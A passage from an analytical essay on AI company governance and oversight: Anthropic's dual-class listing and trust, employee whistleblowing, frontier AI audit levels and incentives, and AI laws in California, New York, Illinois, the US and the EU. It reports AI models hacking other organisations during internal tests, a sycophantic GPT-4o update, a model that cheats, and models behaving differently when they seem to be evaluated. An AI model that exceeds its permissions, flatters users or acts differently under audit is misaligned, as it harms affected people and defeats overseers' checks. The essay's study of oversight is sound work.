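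There is a reasonable argument for a power to override a company's trustees. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. Fortune (2026) describes a paper in which Fried and others use this case to warn that such guardians can harm investors and achieve the opposite of what they intended. Trustees who answer to nobody might, for example, block a safer model because they misunderstood a test. But an override remedies bad judgment only if its holders have better judgment or fewer conflicts of interest than the trustees.

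### What the stock market listing changed

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 with five classes of shares. The public can buy Class A. The seven co-founders together hold the single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters, enough to outvote all other shareholders combined. Those matters include electing the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Before the listing, investors with preferred shares had elected one of those three.

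The founders' control protects Anthropic from shareholders who want it to release a model faster, but also protects the founders from shareholders who think they are being reckless. If most of the founders can't agree how to vote, their votes are split in the same proportions as those of public shareholders. Their control ends once the group has had fewer than three members for 90 days. After that, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover.

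Anthropic employees other than the founders get Class E shares, which have no financial value and carry votes only on limited matters. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. In 2023, OpenAI employees got their board's decision reversed by threatening to leave, whereas Anthropic's employees have a formal role in such a conflict. Anthropic's employees may know more about the models than the trustees, but many of them have much more to lose if a delay hurts the share price.

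The founders' own stakes are also very large. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each holds about 240 million ordinary shares, and that 846.8 million shares make up about 5% of the company. One founder's stake is therefore about

240 / 846.8 × 5% ≈ 1.4%

At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, that is roughly $21 billion. Each founder has pledged to give away 80%, which would leave about $4 billion. The pledge is a good sign, although someone who plans to give money away may still want more to give.

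The trust's majority also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules. This exempts it from having a fully independent committee to nominate directors, and Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee. Anthropic has this status because of its independent trustees, so using it to seat an executive is odd, though the trust still picks its own four directors.

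The trust is not publicly known to have stopped any decision that Anthropic's management wanted. It didn't prevent the company from weakening its pause pledge in February 2026, though the trustees may have agreed with the change. The six-week training delay in November went against Anthropic's commercial interest, at least slightly, and Mowshowitz had read the prospectus as ruling out such a step unless the whole industry took it. But Dario Amodei announced the delay as management's own choice. Anthropic's structure has so far allowed its leaders to make a sacrifice they chose, but nobody knows whether it could force them to make one they opposed.

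### Employees as a check

Employees can warn outsiders only if they can afford to. Until May 2024, OpenAI told departing staff that they could lose shares they had already earned unless they signed a promise never to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. After the news site Vox revealed the terms, Altman apologised, and OpenAI dropped them and released most former employees from the promise. Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements, and said that summer that it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

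Both companies now describe better arrangements. OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in 2024. In that year's version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy and said it would not use non-disparagement terms to discourage public warnings about safety. These are the companies' own accounts, and neither includes what happened to the last person who complained. Each company could publish how many reports it received in a year, how many led to a change, and how many of the people who made them still worked there a year later.

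The law also offers some protection. Since January 2026, California has prohibited large AI developers from punishing employees who work on the most serious risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to a manager who can investigate it. But a danger is catastrophic under the law only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The testers who distrusted the flattering version of GPT-4o would probably have had to rely on older laws, which mostly protect people who report lawbreaking.

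Managers can also weaken a check without punishing anyone. In February 2026, OpenAI broke up its mission alignment team, which was meant to help ensure that the company's technology benefits humanity, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). The team's members may have continued similar work elsewhere in the company, but no team then had that job.

In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, publicly agreed. Another researcher, Marks, said publicly that more senior employees were more worried, and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, according to Fortune (2026).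 It speaks well of Anthropic that a senior employee could say this openly while still working there, but being free to speak doesn't mean employees can change what their company does.

The broadest account of staff opinion is Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published on 24 November and based on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest internal models could be released safely, and that these models had been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared executives would put profit first.

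OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might hold back even at a cost, and that it had already delayed pretraining for a recent model. Amodei announced the six-week delay six days later, so the article probably didn't cause it, though months of pressure from staff may have helped.

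Two dozen people can show that there is a serious dispute, but not how many of their thousands of colleagues agree with them. Worried employees are also more likely than others to talk to a reporter. OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trust could find out how widely the concerns are shared by surveying staff anonymously, with a question about whether the latest model is safe enough for its planned use, and they could publish the results. If 60% of the people who tested a model said it wasn't safe enough and the company released it anyway, outsiders would learn a lot about the model and the company.

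Anthropic's point about internal models also shows a limit of the power to halt a release. Models that Anthropic and OpenAI were testing internally have taken unauthorised actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. A veto over releases would have come too late to prevent these actions, whereas the employees running the tests were in a position to stop them.

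### How much should the leaders' character count?

Anthropic's prospectus, as quoted by KSL, describes its founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". This argument from character has some merit, because no charter anticipates every decision and a chief executive who wants to mislead a board has many ways to do it. Frazier called the choice of Anthropic's trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", so even a structure meant to restrain the founders depends on the character of the people in it.

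Outsiders have some evidence about leaders' character. In the Musk trial, former OpenAI directors testified under oath that Altman had misled them. This is better evidence than gossip, but these directors had fallen out with Altman, and the independent review concluded that his conduct had not required his removal. Leaders' candour matters more here than their charm or good intentions, because directors and trustees mostly learn about a company's models from the people they supervise.

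The opposing view is that users shouldn't have to assess an executive they will never meet. Leaders retire, change their minds and come under pressure, and even a well-meaning one can be wrong about a model. A second body with the power to refuse makes the result depend less on any one person, but only if its judgment is really separate. Suppose a chief executive would approve three in ten dangerous releases, and a committee with its own information would also miss three in ten. If their mistakes are independent, the share that gets past both is

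0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09

If the committee sees only what the chief executive shows it, it might miss eight in ten of the dangers the chief executive missed. The share then rises to

0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24

That is barely better than having no committee. These numbers are invented, but they give a reason to ask whether any such body has its own technical staff, and whether an employee can bring it a worrying test result without going through the chief executive.

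## What is the case for independent oversight, and what would it require?

A committee inside a company is of little use if it sees only what the chief executive shows it, and users see far less than any committee. The argument for letting an independent outsider examine the evidence has four premises:

1. Users can't check most of what a company tells them about its assistant.
2. The company has reasons to make its record look better than it is.
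3. Some of the evidence has to stay confidential, so the company can't simply publish everything.
4. An outsider can examine that evidence competently and report on it honestly.

If all four are true, an outsider can tell users things they cannot learn from public tests or reliably learn from the company.

OpenAI's account of its flattering GPT-4o update did not mention that the update had brought more users back each day. Outsiders learned this because employees talked to reporters, and users cannot count on that happening.

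Companies also have good reasons for some secrecy, since details of dangerous tests or of their defences could help attackers, and users' conversations are private. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) expect confidential information to become more important, partly because developers may use some dangerous systems only internally, where the public can't test them.

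In the summer of 2026, the public learned that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had hacked into other organisations' systems during tests. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public found out only because the companies chose to disclose it. Freedman runs Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification. The article mentions that one victim, Hugging Face, had noticed suspicious activity, but nobody detected Anthropic's incidents at the time. Anthropic found them months later by reviewing its records, and an outside auditor with access could have done the same.

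### What an audit would cover

Brundage and colleagues propose frontier AI audits, in which an independent body with access to non-public information checks a leading developer's safety claims and practices. Besides verifying the claims, auditors would judge the company's conduct against laws, industry standards and its own policies, because a company that claims only to have "thought about safety" would be telling the truth even if it had done almost nothing. Several of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that already test AI models, so they could gain from the proposal.

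The audits would cover four kinds of risk:

- **Intentional misuse:** someone uses an AI system to do harm, such as to carry out a cyberattack or make sexual images of a person without consent.
- **Unintended system behaviour:** the system does something that neither its developer nor its user wanted, such as permanently deleting important files.
- **Information security:** someone steals or tampers with a model, or steals users' data.
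- **Emergent social phenomena:** harm grows out of the way people and AI systems interact, as with emotional dependence, delusions and self-harm.

The last category includes much of the harm that a flattering assistant can do. According to Brundage and colleagues, companies' own safety policies covered that category only partly, so auditors who checked only whether a company followed its policy could miss what matters most to some users.

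If a developer secretly made its assistant favour hotels that paid the developer, the case wouldn't fit neatly into any of the four categories. The developer would intend the behaviour, no criminal would have to misuse the assistant, and each user might lose only €20. Auditors could check OpenAI's promise that ads do not influence answers, but someone would have to add that check to their task.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one product can mislead readers about the rest. For example, an auditor who tested only Google's Gemini 4 Neon could describe it accurately and miss how much more often Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats. A company can also loosen the filters around a model after an audit without changing the model. Excellent security in an app doesn't help if the company stores the model weights on a poorly protected server.

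Auditors would look at computing hardware and management as well as models. If a company can't account for a large share of its computing power, it may have trained a model it didn't disclose. Auditors would also need to know who can approve a release and what happens to employees who object.

Black-box access, the simplest kind, lets auditors send questions to a model and read the answers. With grey-box access, they also see part of how the model produced an answer, such as its written reasoning. White-box access includes the weights and everything the model computes. Auditors may also need a version without safety training or filters, to find out how dangerous the model would be if those protections failed.

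Much of the important evidence lies outside the model. Anyone who questioned the flattering version of GPT-4o could have discovered the flattery, but only someone with access to staff or their messages could have learned that testers had created a Slack channel to discuss it. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko interviews Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo says that giving auditors a million documents is as useless as giving them none, and that they mainly need access to people.

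### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion from very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose assurance levels, which grade how much an audit can establish and how much it relies on the company's own claims.

| Level | Typical length | What auditors can use | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a model, some internal documents, written statements by the company | Differences between documents and practice, undisclosed systems | $300,000–600,000 |
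| 2: moderate | Months | Grey-box access, samples of logs, records of safety decisions, interviews across the company | Problems in areas they didn't sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Several years | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, the right to examine any decision | Very sophisticated deception, tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
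| 4: very high | Continuous | Hardware checks, tamper-evident records, inspections at short notice | Completely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, auditors largely accept the company's statements without checking them. They might report that they questioned a model for three weeks and found no sign that it could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, they rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves. For example, they might repeat some of the company's tests and confirm that it followed its release procedure. Level 4 is meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors, as in arms treaty verification.

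In January 2026, the best existing practice reached only level 1. One of the first examples was a review by the non-profit evaluator METR of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues thought level 2 would be achievable by mid-2026 if companies and auditors agreed on methods and ways to protect secrets. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible, and they guessed the earliest dates would be early 2027 for level 3 and late 2027 for level 4. They recommend level 1 for every frontier developer and level 2 soon for the most advanced.

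Cost is a weak objection for the largest companies. In August 2026, OpenAI's ads were earning $1 million about every nine hours. A small developer, though, might find even a level 1 audit hard to afford.

### On whose terms outsiders test today

Several developers voluntarily let outside evaluators test models before release, according to Apollo Research (2026), which is itself an evaluator. British and American government institutes also run such tests, and have found safety problems that developers fixed before launch. This is good evidence that outside testing can help even when the tester cannot stop a release.

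Developers decide who gets access and for how long, and can influence what the evaluators publish. Brundage and colleagues report that most evaluators get only the access that ordinary customers have. The few with greater access rarely keep it for more than a few weeks, and sometimes have it only for days. Some developers have changed a model while evaluators were testing it, which invalidated the earlier results. The contracts are usually confidential, and an evaluator who publishes harsh findings may worry about not being invited back.

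Users mostly hear about these tests through system cards, the reports developers publish on a model's tests and known risks. Some cards mention outside evaluators without naming them, so readers cannot ask the evaluators whether the summary is fair. Results are also hard to compare. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, acknowledges that its members approach outside assessment differently and that assessors use different methods.

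Anthropic's embedded evaluators should have better terms. Krywko reports that under Dario Amodei's September 2026 proposal, they would get access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable.

A report that explained how to steal a model would make people less safe, so Chiodo goes too far in thinking that any right to remove material defeats the purpose. The better objection is that Anthropic would decide what counts as proprietary. METR's review suggests a partial solution, because METR read an unredacted Anthropic document and could say publicly whether the redactions in the published version were reasonable. If the reviewer and Anthropic disagreed, an arbitrator could decide.

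Chiodo also worries that evaluators who have a desk at the company and go to its Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have become their friends. Replacing evaluators regularly would help, though each new team would need time to learn how the company works.

Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors by 31 December, but these auditors may have less access than described above. The promise is voluntary and sets no date for finishing the audits, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) points out that the underlying accord does not define who may do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's firm sells such assessments and would benefit from strict qualifications, but the accord does leave these questions open. A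 company could keep its promise by hiring a team for a year or by buying a two-week review.

### How much a pass should change someone's mind

Suppose a user thinks there is an even chance that a company is trustworthy. 95% of trustworthy companies would pass a certain audit, but it is shallow, so 60% of untrustworthy ones would pass too. If the company passes, the probability that it is trustworthy rises to

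0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60) ≈ 0.61

If a deeper audit let only 10% of untrustworthy companies through, the probability would be

0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.10) ≈ 0.90

The deeper audit just gets the user to the 0.9 needed for the question about two medicines. The user reaches only 0.61 with the shallow audit, which is more than enough for wedding toast ideas but far too low for the medicine question. Both companies could truthfully advertise that they had passed an independent audit.

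Failing the shallow audit would be strong evidence against a company. Only 5% of trustworthy companies would fail it, compared with 40% of untrustworthy ones, so the probability that the company is trustworthy would fall to about 0.11. Shallow audits can therefore help expose untrustworthy companies, as long as the companies can't hide their failures.

If they can hide them, a pass means much less. Suppose a company may hire three auditors in turn and publish only the best result, and each audit is an independent chance to pass. The share of untrustworthy companies with at least one pass from a shallow audit is then

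1 − 0.4³ ≈ 0.94

Almost every trustworthy company would also have a published pass, so a pass would raise the probability only from 0.50 to 0.52. For the deeper audit, the probability would fall from 0.90 to 0.79. A simple remedy is for companies to announce each audit before it starts and publish at least its conclusion. These probabilities are invented, but real auditors could estimate some of them by planting known faults in a test system and counting how many of the faults different teams find.

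### What financial auditing got right and wrong

Financial auditors have long examined companies' confidential accounts and given investors an opinion on them. Their history shows that outsiders can work with very sensitive information on a large scale, but also what can go wrong when a company pays its own auditor.

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited Enron, the US energy company that collapsed in a fraud scandal. Brundage and colleagues note that Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so the firm stood to lose a lot of money if it upset its client, and it was checking some work it had helped design. The US then restricted firms from selling both services to the same client and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors. Its inspectors have repeatedly raised concerns about carelessness and box-ticking.

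Paying AI auditors the same fee whatever they find is necessary but doesn't remove their conflict of interest. An auditor who earns $1 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for ten years could lose $10 million by publishing one damaging report. A firm with hundreds of clients could afford that loss, but there aren't hundreds of frontier developers. In other fields, rules often treat a client that provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees as a threat to its independence. A specialised auditor that earned equal fees from all nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index would still get 11% from each.

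Someone other than the developer could pay for audits. Brundage and colleagues consider insurers, a fund run by a regulator, and a levy on the whole industry, but they recommend none of these yet because there is little evidence on how well they work. Insurers have good reason to assess risks accurately, since they lose money if they underestimate them. But they would care mainly about harm that leads to successful claims. If an assistant cost millions of users €20 each, or harmed someone in a chat that left no record, an insurer might never have to pay. A levy seems better suited to protecting ordinary users, provided that the people who manage the levy money also choose the auditors.

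### A game between users, developers and auditors

Paying auditors independently doesn't ensure that they work hard. A simple game with three kinds of player, known to economists as an inspection game, shows why. The amounts are invented:

- **Users** gain *B* if they rely on a careful developer and lose *L* if they rely on a careless one. They get nothing if they don't use the assistant.
- **Developers** earn the same revenue whether or not they are careful, because users can't tell the difference. Being careful costs *c* = $10 million. A careless developer that gets caught pays a penalty of *F* = $40 million.
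- **Auditors** can do a thorough audit, which costs them *k* = $1 million and exposes a careless developer with probability *q* = 0.5. Exposing one earns the auditor *w* = $10 million in rewards and new business. A lazy audit costs nothing and exposes nobody.

If a share *d* of audits is thorough, developers do better by being careful when

*dqF* > *c*

With these numbers, more than half of audits must be thorough. But if all developers are careful, there is nobody to expose, and auditors waste $1 million on each thorough audit. They then do better by being lazy, which makes carelessness profitable again. If a share *s* of developers is careless, thorough audits pay only when

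*sqw* > *k*

or when more than one developer in five is careless. Neither side can gain by changing its behaviour once exactly half of audits are thorough and one developer in five is careless. The probability that a developer is careful is then 0.8. Users can sensibly ask its assistant for toast ideas, but they should not rely on it for the question about medicines.

Doubling the penalty to $80 million wouldn't reduce the share of careless developers. The larger penalty would deter developers even if only a quarter of audits were thorough, so auditors could become less thorough until the share of careless developers was back at one in five. Auditors need a reason to be thorough even when they find nothing wrong.

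An oversight body could give auditors a reason to be thorough by repeating one audit in ten and withdrawing the licences of auditors who had been lazy. If a licence is worth $20 million, laziness costs an auditor $2 million on average, more than the $1 million it saves, so all audits are thorough. With the original $40 million penalty, a careless developer can then expect to lose $20 million to save $10 million. Every developer is therefore careful.

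Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" of this kind, modelled on the US accounting oversight board. The game probably exaggerates the problem, because many auditors take pride in their work and would do it properly anyway. It also assumes that the oversight body can recognise a lazy audit, which will be difficult while experts still disagree about what makes an audit good.

### Meta's Oversight Board

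Meta must follow the decisions of an outside body, the Oversight Board, on whether it was right to remove or keep particular posts. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, by one of the Board's founding members, offers the Board as a model for AI companies. When Meta removed a video in which Taiwanese authorities warned people about scams, the Board overturned the decision and Meta reversed course.

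Meta is the only contributor to the trust that funds the Board, and it chose many of the first members, including the article's author. The Board now recruits its own members. The author says that Meta's funding hasn't compromised the Board's independence. That may be true, but a member isn't the best judge, and restoring one video costs Meta almost nothing. A decision that cost Meta hundreds of millions of dollars would be a harder test. The Board's wider recommendations, which could be more expensive to follow, are not binding, although a committee tracks and publishes what Meta does about them.

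The Board also seems to lack the access that an AI auditor would need. When Meta announced that it would use more advanced AI to moderate content, Aswad, Carozza and the Board's other two co-chairs publicly urged it to publish its test results and offered to assess its systems independently, in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. They probably wouldn't have had to ask if the Board already had a right to that access.

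Reviewing individual cases would work less well for assistants than for posts. People whose posts are removed usually know it and can appeal, but someone whose delusion an assistant has encouraged is unlikely to complain. Even a thousand appeals wouldn't show how often the assistant encourages delusions. A similar board for assistants would need test results and privacy-protected samples of conversations, and staff who could analyse both.

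Still, the Oversight Board's rulings on individual cases are binding on Meta, a power that today's AI evaluators lack. Developers could give auditors a similar power over a narrow question, such as whether the company has completed every safety test it promised to run before a launch, and the launch would have to wait if it hadn't.

### Can auditors keep up?

Few people can do this work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on frontier AI safety evaluation at specialised non-profits and government institutes. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team. If nine companies each needed a year-round team of 20, that would take 180 people, a large share of the total.

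Many experts hold shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in a company they audit, but would let recent employees do narrow technical tasks under supervision. They also suggest training university researchers, many of whom already have the technical skills.

Lowering the standard to get more audits done would be risky. The US aviation regulator delegated so much work that Boeing itself certified 96% of the parts for its 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An overseer without its own experts may accept whatever the company's experts tell it. It would be better to start with a few thorough audits of the largest developers, whose assistants reach the most people.

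Leaks are another serious concern, because a spy or competitor could target anyone with access to a model's weights. The British defence and security think tank RUSI (2026) devoted a report to giving outsiders access securely. Auditors can work on the company's premises or on monitored computers, and can divide the work so that nobody sees everything. The concern is strongest for weights and much weaker for the minutes of a safety meeting, so it can't justify refusing all access.

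Audits can also be too slow. Suppose a company replaces its main model every two months and an audit takes three. By the time the auditors report on one model, users will have had its successor for a month. Requiring a full audit before every launch would delay improvements, including safety fixes.

Brundage and colleagues propose more frequent audits for things that change more quickly. Auditors would examine management and safety culture once or twice a year, review major releases as they happen, and use software to watch for smaller changes. If a company changed something important, the previous verdict would lapse until auditors had reviewed the change. Most releases could go ahead on time, but auditors might find a fault only after people had started using the model.

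Fixed checklists make audits faster and easier to compare, but auditors also need secret questions, like Gray Swan's, and time to look for faults that aren't on any list. Security firms already search this way in penetration testing, where a company pays skilled people to break into its systems however they can.

Even secret tests can mislead if a model behaves differently with auditors. In August 2026, the non-profit laboratory Transluce reported that frontier models changed their behaviour depending on who appeared to be asking. Krywko explains that the differences were small on average, but that models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. Auditors could reduce this problem by running some tests through ordinary accounts, with questions written the way real users write them, although a model might still recognise a test from its content.

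An audit could do harm if people read too much into it. Investors often believe that a clean financial audit rules out fraud, but auditors promise only reasonable assurance that the accounts are sound. Similarly, a user might treat a pass in the shallow audit as a 0.9 probability of trustworthiness when it warrants only 0.61. That user may then ask the assistant about medicines and be worse off than with no audit. To prevent this, auditors could publish a short statement of the assurance level, the model and risks they examined, what the company refused to show them, and the date the verdict expires.

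## What do governments already require, and who enforces it?

California and the European Union already impose legal duties on the largest AI developers, and New York and Illinois will do so from January 2027. Such duties can give users confidence without requiring them to judge anyone's motives, but only if somebody checks compliance and the penalty for a violation exceeds what the company gains from it. An independent audit protects users only if the company can't refuse it, and most outside checks on AI companies still need the company's consent.

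### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and imposes its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, they must also publish reports on each model's capabilities, risks and outside evaluations. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and report critical safety incidents to it, normally within 15 days.

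The duty to follow the framework matters most for trust because it makes previously voluntary promises legally binding. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, a large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including breaking its own framework. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty.

Under SB 53, each company writes its own framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, the law therefore didn't prevent Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause. The law also gives companies a reason to write vaguely, because a precise promise becomes a legal risk if a company can defend itself by pointing to its own unclear wording. That same month, Fortune reported an allegation by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards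 its framework called for. OpenAI, which had described the framework's wording as ambiguous, said it was confident it had complied.

No penalty under SB 53 was publicly known by early December 2026. Companies may be complying, or the attorney general may be unable to tell when they aren't. SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit, although SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53.

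*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), explains the thinking behind California's SB 53. Lawmakers may lock in bad rules if they act early or leave people unprotected if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the results, and gives public bodies the power to verify them. Ziosi et al. think California still needs more capacity to evaluate models and better reporting of serious incidents.

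The summer of 2026 showed why the reporting rules need improvement. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the incident in which OpenAI's models hacked another organisation. Scott Wiener, the legislator who wrote the law, considers that a mistake. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, late changes to the bill limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm, which helps explain the omission. An escape that harms nobody is among the most useful incidents for a regulator to learn about, because there is still time to prevent the next one.

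### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same computing power and revenue thresholds as SB 53. Large developers must register with the state and publish a safety framework. All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must publish reports on their models and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

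Under New York's RAISE Act, a new state office called DIGIT takes registrations and oversees incident reporting, while the attorney general enforces the law through an AI unit announced on 17 November (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). DIGIT got its first full-time employee only in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), and it will have to judge reports from companies with thousands of engineers.

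Users won't be able to read the incident reports that AI companies send to New York and California. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out that New York exempts them from its public records law, and California did the same in SB 53. Some secrecy makes sense, because a report may describe a weakness that the company hasn't fixed yet. California will publish anonymised summaries from 2027. But a user who reads that developers reported four incidents in a year still won't know whether all four involved the assistant on their phone. The states could name the company once it has fixed the fault.

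Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), all three states built their laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls this the first such requirement in any US state (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

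People outside Illinois could benefit too, since developers generally offer the same models across the country. How much they benefit will depend on the assurance level of the audits.

### The White House Accord

There is no comparable federal law. Instead, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. The six companies now carrying it out are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They promised strong internal controls and said they would try to ensure that their AI does not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

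The Accord set no dates, so the companies agreed deadlines with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Besides forming safety teams and hiring auditors, each company is to announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of December. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a softer commitment for the same date, under which each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance. Stan reports that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force. His role suits a programme concerned with hacking, but an intelligence chief is unlikely to investigate whether an assistant flatters lonely people.

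The auditors also have a narrow task, which is to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. The assistant that steers users to the €120 hotel would pass, because its designers intended it to do that.

The Accord carries no penalty of its own. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company that ignored a public promise might still face a claim for deceiving consumers, but whoever brought the claim would have to show that the promise was specific enough to break. A promise to hire an external auditor by 31 December is probably specific enough, but a promise to aim to hold a meeting almost certainly isn't.

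### Anthropic's draft federal bill

Anthropic has been circulating a draft of a federal AI safety law in the US Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October 2026. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the draft's terms. The government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal court first.

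The word "imminent" could keep a court from acting in time. Suppose tests show that a model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, but nobody is known to be trying. A court might well decide that the danger is foreseeable but not imminent, and by the time someone was trying, millions of people could already have the model. Requiring the government to go to court does protect developers from officials who want to punish a company for political reasons. A law could let the government suspend a model for, say, 14 days, and keep that protection by requiring it to win in court to extend the suspension.

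Independent evaluators would check developers' models and tell the Commerce Department about imminent risks within 72 hours. The developer could pay them, provided the fee didn't depend on the result. Evaluators would certify themselves and need no licence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, warned that they would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. That competition would encourage shallow audits, because a careless developer gains nothing by choosing the evaluator most likely to find its failures.

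The draft would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights. That would cover most of what SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 require, so Illinois's audits might never begin, depending on the final wording. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill that a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House in July. He argues that the draft could even make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today.

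Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the text translated ideas the company had long argued for, that the company had shown it to a few congressional offices, and that it left out some things Anthropic wants. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, agrees that a draft bill needn't include everything its sponsor wants, but thinks it's a bad sign that Anthropic offered this one as a starting point. Anthropic has since said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company will rewrite it.

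Anthropic has supported regulation more than most of its rivals and deserves some credit for that. But its private draft is better evidence of what it wants from Congress than its essays are, and the public saw the draft only because someone leaked it.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act has put duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. For models that were on the market before the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply. Every developer covered must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on its model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data.

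The EU's AI Act sets stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must test these models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. California's law focuses on disasters, but under the Act a serious incident can be a single death or serious harm to one person's health, so a company might have to report a case like Adam Raine's if it happened in Europe.

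The European Commission's AI Office checks whether companies comply. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU AI Act doesn't require a yearly outside audit of these models, so oversight depends largely on how often the AI Office does its own checks.

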